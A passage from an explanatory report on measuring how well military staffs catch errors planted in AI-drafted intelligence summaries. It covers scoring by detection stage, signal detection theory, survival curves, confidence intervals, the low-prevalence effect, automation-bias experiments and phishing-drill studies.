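The manual also excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. Yet it defines hallucinations in its glossary and lists them among the problems that test plans must consider. So an officer testing a chatbot that drafts intelligence summaries can apply the manual's requirement about users but isn't required to.

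Guidance for the development stage is similar. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells test teams to expect a demand for evidence that operators can identify harmful behaviour and stop it promptly. It leaves the particular problems of testing generative AI to later editions. Several of its recommendations would improve a planted-error test:

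- Measure users' trust under different conditions and compare it with how well the system performs.
- Measure workload in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- Use more than people's own reports to measure their awareness of the situation.
- Judge training on representative personnel, and not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

Unrepresentative participants are a particular risk in a test event, because organisers may be tempted to invite the officers who know the AI system best. Their catch rate would be a poor guide to that of an ordinary night shift.

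In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Army researchers Short, Cady and colleagues collected measures of trust from over 80 soldiers in table-top, force-on-force and simulated events, and while engineers were integrating equipment. Their work suggests that researchers can use a common set of measures in both table-top events and the field. However, they were studying AI-enabled weapons, and measures of trust don't show how many errors users catch.

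The Defense Innovation Unit's plan comes closer to the design described here. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the unit also wants to simulate operational stress and failing networks "in a controlled, reproducible environment". The unit also asks for automated attacks on the AI, such as hostile prompts, which would test the model's defences rather than the staff's ability to notice a false sentence. If a contractor builds the system, organisers could add planted errors to the system's comparison of humans with and without AI.

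As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies for weapon systems by the end of the year, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office. The new rules may not cover a chatbot that summarises reports, because it isn't a weapon system. The office that issued the 2024 manual also has fewer people to write and enforce procedures for generative AI. After a May 2025 order from the Secretary of Defense, it significantly cut its civilian staff posts, including posts for officers who assess individual weapon programmes. The GAO warns that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continues.

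## How is detection scored, and how many planted errors are enough?

The most useful score for a staff is the share of planted errors it corrects before they affect a decision, reported with its false alarms. Twenty planted errors are enough to identify a staff that hardly checks, but too few to distinguish staffs of similar ability. Before the exercise starts, controllers need to decide what counts as a catch, whose catches count and when the time limit ends, because each choice can change the score substantially.

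### From noticing an error to removing it

The process of catching an error can stop at any of five stages. The table shows these stages for one planted error from the Orlen exercise, a bridge limit given as 60 tonnes instead of 40, along with hypothetical counts for all 20 planted errors.

| Stage | What happens to the bridge error | Where controllers find the evidence | Errors that got this far |
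| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | An officer doubts the figure. | Private notes, interviews | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Voiced | The officer flags the line or tells a colleague. | Messages, comments in the document | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Checked | Someone compares the figure with the engineers' report. | File logs, calls to the control group | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Corrected | Someone changes the summary to 40 tonnes. | Saved versions of the summary | 11 of 20 (55%) |
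| Removed | The movement order and every other product that copied the figure now give 40 tonnes. | A search of all products | 8 of 20 (40%) |

This staff could truthfully report a catch rate of 85% or of 40%. The lower figure matters more to the commander, because a corrected summary doesn't help if the movement order still sends 55-tonne tanks over the bridge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges human oversight in general by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

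Noticing is the hardest stage to record, since a doubt leaves no trace unless the officer writes it down. Controllers can ask about doubts in an interview, but they should do so before revealing the errors, because officers who know the answers can easily remember a line as having looked odd. The first recorded challenge is much easier to time, so controllers normally measure time to detection from when the error reaches the staff to that challenge.

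The losses between stages suggest what to fix. In the table, officers kept quiet about three errors they had noticed, perhaps because they didn't want to hold up the work. Another three errors survived in other products after someone had corrected the summary, so this headquarters may need a record of which orders draw on which summary. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring from intervention, and point out that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. An analyst might, for example, spot the false limit at 07:00 but have no power to stop the movement order.

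Some cases need a scoring rule in advance. An officer who asks "Are we sure about this summary?" hasn't identified any error and shouldn't get credit for all 20 errors. An officer who challenges the bridge's limit and then changes it to another wrong figure, 50 tonnes, has voiced a doubt but hasn't corrected the error. The stages can also happen in a different order, as when someone opens the engineers' report before telling anybody, so controllers should record the time of each stage.

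### Why confidence and visible checking are poor substitutes

Asking officers how well they checked, or watching them check, would take fewer resources than planting errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a similar choice for regulators, between simple checklists that may not work and resource-intensive tests with real overseers.

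The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 people programmed with an AI agent, shows how misleading the easily collected measures can be. The hidden defects in the agent's code were silent, meaning the automatic checks supplied with the task didn't reveal them. The instructions included a warning that those checks covered only basic functions. The researchers traced what participants did in 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects.

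| What the participant did | Attempts | Share of 71 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed the defect (including two fixed by another route) | 28 | 39% |

In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants who reran the supplied example had visibly checked the code, but that example couldn't reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, an officer might open the engineers' report to confirm the name of the bridge and never look at its load limit, yet a file log would show that the officer had consulted the right document.

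Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of the two rounds, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Counting checks would also have hidden a large improvement. Participants went beyond the required test in 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, and they interpreted the results better.

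Some indirect measures tracked whether participants caught the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into repairing what they had found. They also rated their own checking as more thorough when they caught the defect. But this rating was informative only relative to the same person's usual rating, so it couldn't show which of two people was more careful. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably indicate whether a participant had caught the defect.

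These were short programming tasks, so the 39% is weak evidence about intelligence summaries. The gap between checking for errors and catching them may even be wider in a headquarters, because an officer has to find a document that contradicts the summary, while a programmer can run code and see it fail.

### One officer or the whole staff?

The catch rate also depends on whether controllers score each person or the staff as a whole. If six officers read the same summary and each independently catches 18% of the errors, the staff catches 1 − 0.82⁶, or about 70%. False alarms add up in the same way, so if each officer challenges 1% of the clean items, the staff challenges about 6%.

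People rarely work quite independently. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find the letter E and ignore the letter F in noisy images made to resemble mammograms. One image in ten contained an E. People working alone found about 40% of the Es, and pairs found 71%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

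Two independent searchers who each find 40% would find about 64% between them, so these pairs did slightly better than that. But the members of each pair searched alone, believing that a partner was searching the same images, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. In a second experiment, the second searcher could see the first one's marks and spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more than people working alone.

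The staff's overall score is the right one for the commander, with credit for a catch no matter who makes it. Individual records are still useful for tracing an error from desk to desk and deciding who needs training. They should include only the officers who opened the summary, because someone who never saw it can't have missed an error in it.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A staff can raise its catch rate by checking better or simply by challenging more. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to tell the two apart. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish errors from correct outputs, from response bias, their tendency to report an error on given evidence. Controllers can calculate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of planted errors that the staff flags, and the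 false-alarm rate *F*, the share of clean items that it flags:

d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the area under the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above it, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A staff that flags errors and clean items at the same rate has a sensitivity, d', of zero, however high that rate is. The criterion, c, measures how much suspicion the staff needs before it flags a statement. It is positive if the staff flags sparingly and negative if it flags readily.

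Two invented staffs that read the same 200-statement summary show how the measures work.

| | Staff A | Staff B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors flagged | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Clean items flagged | 9 of 180 (5%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| z(*H*) | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| z(*F*) | −1.64 | −0.52 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.56 | −0.38 |

Staff B catches more errors but is worse at telling them from correct statements. The formula predicts that if Staff A became suspicious enough to raise 54 false alarms, at the same sensitivity, it would catch 19 of the 20 errors. If Staff B cut its false alarms to nine, it would catch only about 11.

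Staff B's result could still be the better one in practice. Staff B misses four fewer errors than Staff A but raises 45 more false alarms, so its result is better if a miss does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible if the error would send tanks over a weak bridge, but much less so if it is a misspelt village name. Workload also matters. At ten minutes per flag, Staff A needs just under four hours to follow up its 23 flags, while Staff B needs 12 hours for its 72.

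The balance between misses and false alarms depends on prevalence, the share of statements that contain an error. If only one statement in a hundred were false and both staffs kept their rates, Staff B would miss two fewer errors per 1,000 statements but raise about 248 more false alarms. A miss would have to do about 124 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify Staff B's approach. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) covers the general case, calculating the best criterion from how common the targets are, how sensitive the detector is, and how much harm or benefit each outcome brings. Controllers need to state those harms and benefits before they call a staff too suspicious or too trusting.

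A change in software can move the criterion (c) without affecting overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those without AI, and people who knew more about the task were just as prone to this shift. A headquarters that changes its interface should therefore look at c as well as accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether a new interface would make a staff flag more or less, because a hit meant finding a real theme, not catching the AI in a mistake.

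The sign of c can also be confusing, because a negative value in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) means that people tend to accept an AI's advice, while in a planted-error test it means that they tend to challenge the AI's statements.

Perfect scores need an adjustment because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. One common method, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses, replaces a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. A staff that catches 20 of 20 errors then has a hit rate of 97.5%, while a staff that catches 10 of 10 has a hit rate of 95%. The second staff's d' is lower only because its test was shorter.

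The formulas also assume that the suspicion aroused by errors and by clean items follows two bell curves of equal width. A mixture of easy and hard errors may violate this assumption. d' must also refer to the same unit throughout, because the six officers who each catch 18% of errors and challenge 1% of clean items have a d' of about 1.4 individually and 2.1 as a staff. Controllers should therefore publish the four raw counts along with d' and c, so that others can check them.

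### How fast is fast enough?

Errors that the staff never catches have no detection time, and leaving them out can make the average detection time too low. *Censored Data Analysis* (Lillard, 2013), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon on testing, illustrates this with ten test runs in which the searcher had about six hours to find a target. In seven runs, the searcher found the target after 1.8 to 5.3 hours, with an average of 3.3 hours. The other three runs ended without a detection after 5.8, 6.1 and 6.2 hours, so the average detection time for all ten must be at least 4.1 hours.

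Statisticians call such cases censored, because the observation stopped before the event happened. Medical researchers often face this problem, since many patients are still alive or free of disease when a study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the share of patients who have not yet had the event at each point in time. In a staff exercise, the event is catching an error, so the curve shows the share of errors still uncaught.

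At each catch, the analyst multiplies the current share by the fraction of errors still under observation that remain uncaught. In this invented example, the controllers plant ten errors and withdraw one after four hours because events in the simulation have made it true.

| Hours after arrival | What happens | Errors under observation just before | Share still uncaught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
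| 1 | The staff catches one | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 2 | The staff catches one | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 3 | The staff catches one | 8 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 4 | Controllers withdraw one | 7 | 70% |
| 5 | The staff catches one | 6 | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 8 | The staff catches one | 5 | 58% × 4/5 = 47% |
| 12 | The exercise ends | 4 | 47% |

On a graph, the curve starts at 100% and steps down at every catch. A steep stretch means that the staff is finding errors quickly, and a flat stretch means that it is finding none. The median time to detection is the time when the curve first reaches or crosses 50%, which is eight hours in this case. If the curve levels off above 50%, the exercise has no median. The five errors that the staff caught took 3.8 hours on average, but this average makes detection look faster than it was because it leaves out the errors that the staff missed, which were nearly half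 of those planted. The last steps of a curve are the least certain because they rest on the fewest errors.

The method works only if the withdrawn errors were as likely to be caught later as those that stayed. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a drug trial because they are getting worse. The equivalent in an exercise is a controller who withdraws an error because the staff is about to act on it. The staff was least likely to catch these errors, so removing them makes the curve look too good.

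Lillard's briefing fits a mathematical curve to the times, which gets more information from each run than a yes or no. In the ten-run example, this made the confidence interval for the chance of detection 16% narrower. To show that a system beats an 80% detection requirement by ten percentage points, testers would need 26 runs with this method instead of 39. Needing fewer runs would be useful in an exercise with few planted errors.

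But the method assumes that the searcher would eventually have found every missed target. The web page *evaluating mixture cure models*, by a former intern at the same institute, points out that this assumption can fail in military tests, since a chemical detector may never respond to some samples however long the test lasts. Staffs are likely to have the same problem, because they may have no reason to reopen the summary once the movement order has gone out. Lillard also warns that small data sets with many censored cases produce too many false positives.

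A headquarters most needs to catch an error before it affects a decision. Two staffs might both find the five Orlen errors, whose deadlines run from 09:00 to 16:00. One works in order of deadline and challenges each error ten minutes before it would affect a decision, taking 5 hours 38 minutes on average. The other starts with the night's drone plan and works backwards. It finds three errors by 09:00, the bridge error at 10:30 and the invented rocket battalion at 11:00, averaging 3 hours 6 minutes. The second staff is much faster, but by the time it finds the last two errors, the tanks have orders to use the weak bridge and the drones are searching an empty forest.

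The share caught in time would be 100% for the first staff and 60% for the second. This score is also simple to calculate, because any error not caught by its deadline counts as a miss. Survival curves are still useful for showing how much a staff would gain from an extra hour, or whether it mostly stops catching errors after the morning briefing.

### How certain is a score from 20 errors?

Staff A caught 14 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%, but it might have caught 12 or 16 from a different set of equal difficulty. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 48% to 85%. The staff might therefore miss about half of all such errors or only about one in seven.

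These figures come from a method called the Wilson interval. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with so few items. For 19 catches out of 20, its upper limit is above 100%. For 20 out of 20, its interval has zero width, which implies that the staff would never miss an error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results from AI benchmarks, which pose the same statistical problem. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method for a single score.

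A perfect score deserves particular caution. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, consider small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If a staff misses a share *m* of errors, its chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The upper limit for *m* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 20 errors, this gives about 14%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a quicker method, the "rule of three", for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. It divides 3 by the number of cases, which gives 15% here. So a staff that catches every error in a 20-error exercise could still be missing about one error in seven. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 errors in a row.

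With only 20 planted errors, controllers can say that Staff A and Staff B differ in how readily they flag items, but not that they differ in skill. Staff B raised 54 false alarms to Staff A's 9, a gap far too large to be chance, so Staff B is almost certainly the readier to flag. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method also gives a probability of about 93% that Staff B really has the higher catch rate. But the approximate 95% interval for Staff A's lead in d', the measure of skill, runs from −0.65 to 1.38, which includes zero.

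### When errors share a staff

All these intervals assume that each error is an independent trial, like a coin toss. But in an exercise, the same people read all the errors on the same day, so if the watch officer is exhausted, several may get through. Statisticians measure this dependence with the within-staff correlation, which is 0 if results from the same staff are no more alike than results from different staffs, and 1 if each staff catches either everything or nothing.

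*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, for studies that assign whole groups of students instead of individuals. With *m* now standing for the number of errors per staff and ρ for the correlation, the design effect is 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Ten staffs with ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2 have a design effect of 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so their 100 errors give only as much information about the average staff as about 36 independent errors (100/2.8). If the staffs catch 70 of the 100, the 95% interval is roughly 54% to 82%, instead of 60% to 78%.

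*Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* uses the same arithmetic for a trial in which surgeons place about ten electrodes in each patient. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial needed 90 electrodes per group instead of 32.

More staffs are worth much more than more errors per staff:

| Staffs | Errors for each staff | Total errors | Equivalent number of independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
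| 5 | 20 | 100 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 83 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a single staff can never provide more information about staffs in general than five independent errors would, even if it reads thousands of planted errors.

Nobody has published a correlation for military staffs, so 0.2 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20, so 0.2 is a cautious choice. Organisers can estimate the correlation after the first few exercises, though only roughly with ten staffs. The correction is also approximate in small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

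### What this means for ranking units

A ranking of headquarters would mostly reflect luck if their staffs were about equally good at catching errors. If ten staffs each catch 75% of errors in the long run, the best and worst scores on a 20-error test would typically differ by about six, perhaps 18 and 12. A general who saw those scores might well praise one commander and reprimand another for a difference due to chance.

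Fewer planted errors are needed to tell staffs apart if their true catch rates differ widely, and a high within-staff correlation may be a sign that they do. At a correlation of 0.2, the true catch rates of staffs averaging 70% would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Ten errors per staff would then give scores a reliability of about 0.7. Airport screeners' scores reached that level only after about 100 planted threats each. If staffs differed as little as those screeners, the correlation would be only about 0.02, and chance would account for most of the variation in ten-error scores.

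Even a reliable score from one exercise may reflect conditions that day rather than the staff's lasting ability. If a staff missed ten planted errors because its intelligence chief was ill, all ten misses would indicate the same weak performance, and a second exercise a month later might reverse the ranking. Separating lasting ability from temporary conditions requires repeated exercises.

The number of planted errors needed depends on what the organisers want to find out. The table's comparisons of two staffs use the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

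| Question | Planted errors needed |
| --- | --- |
| Does this staff miss fewer than 5% of errors? | 59, if it catches all of them |
| Is a staff that catches 90% better than one that catches 70%? | About 60 for each staff |
| Is a staff that catches 80% better than one that catches 70%? | About 290 for each staff |
| What does the average staff catch, to within 10 percentage points? | About 230, spread over 23 staffs (correlation 0.2) |

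Giving both staffs the same errors would usually reduce the numbers for the two comparisons, because an unusually hard error then affects both scores.

Organisers also have to decide how much certainty is worth the expense, and they can't settle that with statistics. Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *How Much Testing is Enough?*, reviewed 25 years of American military testing and concluded that no single approach answers the question in their title. They rated progress on that question as minimal for AI and autonomous systems, and found that the Pentagon had no standard way to account for the cost of tests.

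An exercise with 20 planted errors can still justify action when the result is extreme. If a staff catches only 4 of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%, so its checking is poor even at the upper end of that range. A commander can act on that result without knowing whether another headquarters would have caught 12 or 15.

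## Does being tested change how a staff checks?

Testing a staff probably changes how it checks, so its score in an exercise can be better than its everyday performance. Planting fabrications makes errors more common than in ordinary work, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. Officers may also read more carefully because they know about the test, suspect one or remember failing the last. Some of that extra care can outlast the exercise. In laboratory experiments, people who had once seen an automated aid fail were much better at catching the same kind of failure later. Large field studies of fake scam emails give less support for repeated drills.

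### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the founding experiments on the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (d'), so people could still tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare. But it raised the criterion (c), so people needed stronger evidence before reporting a target. The average rise was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. It may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts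 and the researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Experts are also affected. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists who read mammograms missed 30% of the cancers in clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since specialists may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

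How often each type of target appears also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of trials from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A staff that often sees wrong numbers in its model's drafts could likewise stay alert to numbers but still accept the first invented military unit it meets.

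Emails resemble what a staff reads more than pictures do. In a 2018 paper, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people process 300 emails in a simulated office job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

The evidence on machine advice is less clear. The review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, but a later experiment did not show this pattern. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed its first wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of another 22 did so after twenty. The longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make students more likely to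 follow a wrong one, though groups of 22 are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

A staff may also be less affected than laboratory volunteers because it gets less feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Someone who hears "correct, nothing there" fifty times learns to expect nothing, but intelligence officers seldom find out whether the lines they didn't challenge were true. In some sorting tasks without feedback, when clear cases became rarer, people shifted the other way and began to count doubtful ones.

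### What one error in ten does to the score

The Orlen summary has 20 errors in 200 statements. Suppose the staff's model normally gets only two in 200 wrong. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that would do the least total harm:

c = (1/d') × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)]

Here *p* is the prevalence of errors and ln is the natural logarithm. When *p* falls from 10% to 1%, the odds against a statement being false rise from 9:1 to 99:1, an 11-fold increase. The best criterion therefore rises by ln(11)/d', whatever the two harms are.

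Staff A, the more sparing of the two invented staffs in the scoring example, had a d' of 2.17 and a c of 0.56. If it adjusted to the rarer errors fully, or only halfway, its results would change as follows:

| | Criterion (c) | Errors caught | Clean items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise, 10% of statements false | 0.56 | 70% | 5% |
| Ordinary work, half the adjustment | 1.11 | 49% | 1.4% |
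| Ordinary work, full adjustment | 1.67 | 28% | 0.3% |

The staff is equally skilled in all three rows. Its lower catch rate in ordinary work wouldn't be a sign of carelessness, because following up a doubt is less likely to uncover an error when errors are rare. Nobody has measured how much a real staff adjusts its checking, so the table shows only how large the overstatement could be.

Controllers can't avoid the problem by scoring only the model's natural errors, because planted errors can make people better at finding the natural ones too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 25 of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to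 25%, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from the impression that Ts were common, not from the feedback alone.

Planting errors at a realistic rate would remove this distortion but take far more text. At one false statement in a hundred, 20 planted errors need 2,000 statements, or ten summaries the size of the Orlen one. An option that needs less text is to give some teams a summary with 20 errors and others a summary with only four of the same errors. If the first group catches the four shared errors more often, the difference is a rough measure of how much the summary with 20 errors overstates a staff's ability to catch them.

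### Warned, suspicious or caught out before

Officers can check harder than usual because controllers have told them that the text contains planted errors, because they suspect it does, or because they learned that they had missed planted errors in an earlier exercise. Organisers can choose at random which teams to warn and which to put through an earlier drill, but they can't assign suspicion and have to measure it instead.

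The best time to ask officers whether they suspected a test is after the last deadline and before the debriefing, because once they know the truth, many will believe they had guessed it. Controllers can start with an open question, such as whether anything about the summary seemed unusual, and only then ask whether the officer thought someone had planted errors and when that idea first arose. They need to know when it arose because the planted errors can themselves make officers suspicious. An officer who finds an invented battalion at 07:00 and an impossible drone schedule at 07:20 may conclude that this is a test and read everything after that differently.

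How much officers know beforehand determines what the catch rate measures:

| Type of test | What the staff knows | What the catch rate measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | This summary contains planted errors | How well the staff can check when it tries |
| Partly announced | Some summaries this month may contain planted errors | How well it checks when a test is always possible |
| Unannounced | Nothing about planted errors | Something close to its ordinary checking, if nobody suspects |

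Comparing announced and unannounced tests helps explain why a staff misses errors. Suppose teams that know errors have been planted catch 16 of 20 on average, while similar teams that don't know catch 9. The four that even the warned teams miss suggest a lack of skill, time or accessible evidence. The unwarned teams could probably have caught the other seven if they had looked, so more time or better files may not help with those. An announcement shouldn't give the number of errors, because a team that knows there are 20 will stop looking once it has found 20.

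Hunter and colleagues consider unannounced drills the most realistic, but only the first can be fully unannounced. After its debriefing, the staff know that drills happen, so every later one is at least partly announced. This may not be a defect if an army intends to run drills permanently, because its staff will then ordinarily work knowing that a drill is possible. But results from these later drills don't apply to a headquarters that has never had one. Keeping a staff uninformed also raises the question of consent.

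### What people learn from seeing a machine fail

The best evidence on the effect of being caught out comes from a series of experiments in Berlin. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check each diagnosis by clicking on gauges, which showed their readings for ten seconds.

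Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training and only told others that the aid might fail. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants who hadn't seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it. In an earlier report on this work, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the gauges more often while the aid was silent.

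Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. All participants were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training. In the main session, the aid worked properly for nine faults and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of those who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

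The second time the aid failed to raise an alarm, the gap had almost closed, at 22% against 18%, presumably because the warned group had now experienced a failure too. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of all participants followed it, with no difference between the groups, so practice with missing alarms had not protected them against false statements. The experiment counted only 23 people's results, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 80% and 18% is too large to put down to chance.

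The 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues was larger, with 88 students. Half saw the aid make one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had seen no earlier failure. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking didn't decline as trust returned. They looked at 97% of the gauges they needed, compared with 92% for the other students.

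Some students looked at the gauges and still missed the error. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge that contradicted it, and four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. The equivalent in a headquarters would be an officer who opens the engineers' report, sees "40 tonnes" and still approves 60.

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some participants still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail. The results also suggest that experiencing a failure reduces the bias more than hearing about one. However, all three experiments used the same simulation, and each lasted only hours, while military exercises are months apart.

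Becker and colleagues found a similarly narrow benefit in visual search. When people had to look for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. When even a fifth of the planted targets were Os, they got a little better at finding Os too. This is an argument for planting every type of error that matters, including omissions. A staff that practices only on wrong numbers may become very good at checking numbers but still miss what a summary leaves out.

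### What phishing drills have achieved

Hunter and colleagues see the fake scam emails that companies use to test their staff as a business model for reliance drills. Anyone who clicks the link in one usually gets a short lesson immediately, known as embedded training. The paper cites a 2022 study by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun to describe how services that send these emails operate, but doesn't discuss the study's main finding, which is awkward for the proposal.

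Lain and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Embedded training did not make people more resistant, and could even make them more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because they took the drills as a sign that the company was handling the danger for them. Employees also had a button for reporting suspicious messages, and their combined reports gave the company a practical way to detect new attacks.

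In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues published a randomised trial of phishing training at the University of California San Diego's health system, covering more than 19,500 employees and ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and people who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than people who hadn't. Most employees spent very little time on the lesson that appeared after they clicked.

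The content of the fake message made far more difference than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update a password, compared with about 31% for a fake notice about holiday policy. Likewise, if a headquarters catches 50% of planted errors in March and 80% in September, the September errors may have been easier. To measure improvement, organisers need sets of errors of known difficulty and should randomise which set each staff receives first.

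These results seem to conflict with the Berlin experiments, where a single failure had a large effect, but the situations differ. The Berlin students had spent hours learning exactly which gauges could disprove a diagnosis, and monitoring the system was their main task. An office worker who clicks on a fake email is busy with something else and can close the lesson immediately. A staff exercise is closer to Berlin if the debriefing traces the false bridge limit through the headquarters and the officers practise finding the engineers' report. It is much closer to the phishing drills if an officer receives an automatic message that reads "You missed a planted error".

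The reporting result also suggests that drills can be useful even if they don't make each officer more vigilant. Controllers can test whether one person's doubt about a summary reaches everyone who has used it, and a headquarters can pass on such doubts more reliably with a better reporting procedure.

### When checking goes too far

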